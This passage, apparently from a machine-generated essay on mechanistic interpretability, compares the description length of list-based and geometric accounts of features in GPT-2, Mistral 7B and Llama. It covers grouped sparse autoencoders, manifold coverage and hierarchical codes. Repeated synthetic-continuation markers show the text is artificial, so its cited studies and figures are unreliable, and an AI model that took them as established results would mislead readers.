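| 3 | 16,405 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 20,508 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 28,714 | 1.0 |

The geometric account is 42 numbers longer than the list if it includes all six axes. At least three axes are probably necessary, because the weekday representation that Engels and colleagues found also has an axis for intensity.

As a rule of thumb, placing n values in k dimensions shortens the list by a factor of n/(k + 1). A plain circle places the 12 months in two dimensions, so it shortens the list by a factor of 4. The full set of eleven waves does not shorten it at all unless a formula or a shared seasonal pattern replaces the individual coordinates. The reduction is greatest when many values fit in few dimensions, which makes the character count an unusually favourable example.

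For calendar sums, a rotation could replace a table of 49 combinations of day and offset with a single angle, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to use that rotation. The shorter description would predict most answers correctly but mispredict what happens inside the model, for instance when researchers copy the unreduced sum into an addition prompt. With a correction added for each such failure, the description would no longer be shorter.

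### What groups of directions save in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi built a language-model method similar to the block method for images. Their autoencoder switches on whole groups of directions, and strengths within a group can be positive or negative. A penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs.

On GPT-2, they compared it with ordinary autoencoders of the same size, each with 24,576 directions and about 120 active numbers per token. In an ordinary autoencoder, these are 120 separate features. In theirs, they are 20 groups of six. One can work out how many bits it takes to report which ones are active:

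log₂ C(24,576, 120) ≈ 1,089 bits for separate features,

log₂ C(4,096, 20) ≈ 179 bits for groups,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 7 bits per strength, plus one for the sign within groups, the totals are about 1,929 and 1,139 bits. So grouping would shorten the message by about 41 percent if the errors were equal.

Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with each method's reconstructions and measured how well it still predicted text, on a scale from 0 (activations set to zero) to 100 percent (original activations). The groups reached 98.7 percent and the ordinary autoencoders 99.6 to 99.7, so the groups lost three to four times as much predictive performance. We can't tell from these scores how many of the 790 bits saved would be needed to eliminate the difference. A fair test would adjust both methods until their errors matched.

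The groups did keep related values together. For a family such as the weekdays, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the one group, or up to six ordinary features, that best detected it. They then trained a classifier on the strengths of the group or features to tell which member of the family was present. The classifier was right 86 percent of the time with groups, compared with 69 percent with the best ordinary autoencoder.

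A group is harder to describe in words than an ordinary feature. When a language model wrote a label for each group or feature and used it to predict where that group or feature would be active, groups scored 83 percent and ordinary features 86 to 88. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so a complete label would have to cover all four. A person has to read the labels too, but bit counts usually omit them. For example, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures the conciseness of an autoencoder's explanation by the bits needed for the feature strengths, although the explanation itself is in natural language.

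Counting units can also exaggerate the saving. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 ordinary features that respond to names of months, but only eight groups. If each group is six directions wide, as in GPT-2, the eight groups contain 48 directions. The main contributors were 12 features and two groups, and at that width the two groups would also contain 12 directions in total.

### How much of a model the known shapes cover

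If a share s of the whole description belongs to manifolds, and geometry makes that part f times shorter, the total shrinks by

s(1 − 1/f).

When s is half a percent, compressing by a factor of 24 saves less than half a percent overall. If s were 50 percent, a factor of only 1.6 would save 19 percent. The total saving therefore depends more on coverage than on how well the best examples compress.

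Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of a language model is covered by manifolds, either as a share of its features or as a share of the variance in its activations. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous", but their evidence consists of concepts such as age and temperature, which they chose because these vary continuously. Their results show that such concepts often form curves, but give little indication of how much of the model they make up.

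Engels and colleagues came closest to a survey when they searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and recognized three circles. That rate, 0.3 percent, is probably too low as a measure of coverage. One explanation they offer for finding so few is that most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, so flat plots would miss them.

The block methods suggest much higher coverage. In DINOv3, blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. But in Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on artificial data, groups that matched a truly one-dimensional feature still spread over about four dimensions, and over seven without the penalty. Their method and measure differ from those used for DINOv3, so the size of the error may not carry over. Still, a group that uses several dimensions may contain only a direction. Even when a group really has three dimensions, its values may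 not lie on a curve with a short description.

Coverage also depends on how often a shape is used. The counting features are active at most tokens of line-wrapped text, so their share of the message there is larger than their share of all features, which is ten in 10 million. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features, if three of them cover one curve, sending a position on the curve instead would save roughly 36 of the 1,405 bits, or 2.6 percent. Large savings would require many such curves to be active at once.

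### Who pays for the choice of scale

One objection is that these sums make the geometric description look shorter than it is. A researcher had to choose characters since the last newline as the relevant quantity, rather than tokens, words or the fraction of the line already filled. The 25,476 numbers don't include that choice or the failed attempts before it.

Stating which scale was chosen takes few bits, though. Picking one out of a thousand candidates takes 10 bits, and one out of a million takes 20, while the curve's numbers take about 178,000 bits at 7 bits each. The features need the same scale, since a label such as "35 to 55 characters" depends on it. The sums leave out the research needed to find the scale, but that work doesn't lengthen the resulting description.

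The objection is stronger for shapes that nobody can interpret. If a search finds a curve and no one knows what its coordinate means, the curve still shortens the message to the friend, who only has to rebuild activations, but it does little to help a person understand the model. Automatic methods would therefore have to find what a coordinate means, as well as its shape, before they could extend the savings to quantities that researchers don't already know how to measure.

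### Facts without a scale

Many things a language model represents, such as dog breeds and most names, places and isolated facts, don't fall along a scale. A simplex for such a category takes as many dimensions as a list of its members if we count the part the members share, so using geometry does little to shorten the description.

One reply is that a description can exploit other kinds of structure. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using hierarchy. An ordinary dictionary might have one feature for birds and another for all other animals. They would instead first report whether an animal is present, and only then whether it is a bird. If H(p) is the average number of bits needed to report an event with probability p, the two codes cost

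H(p_bird) + H(p_animal − p_bird) for separate features,

H(p_animal) + p_animal · H(p_bird / p_animal) for the hierarchy.

The hierarchy is always shorter, but for rare concepts the difference nearly vanishes. If half of all animals mentioned are birds and animals appear at half of all tokens, the hierarchy saves 7.6 percent. The saving falls to 0.7 percent if animals appear at one token in ten, and to 0.04 percent at one in a hundred. The features of a sparse autoencoder are mostly rare, so a hierarchy would do little to shorten reports of which ones are active.

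Geometry could save more in describing what the model does, because a single rule for all animal words shortens that description no matter how rarely animals come up.
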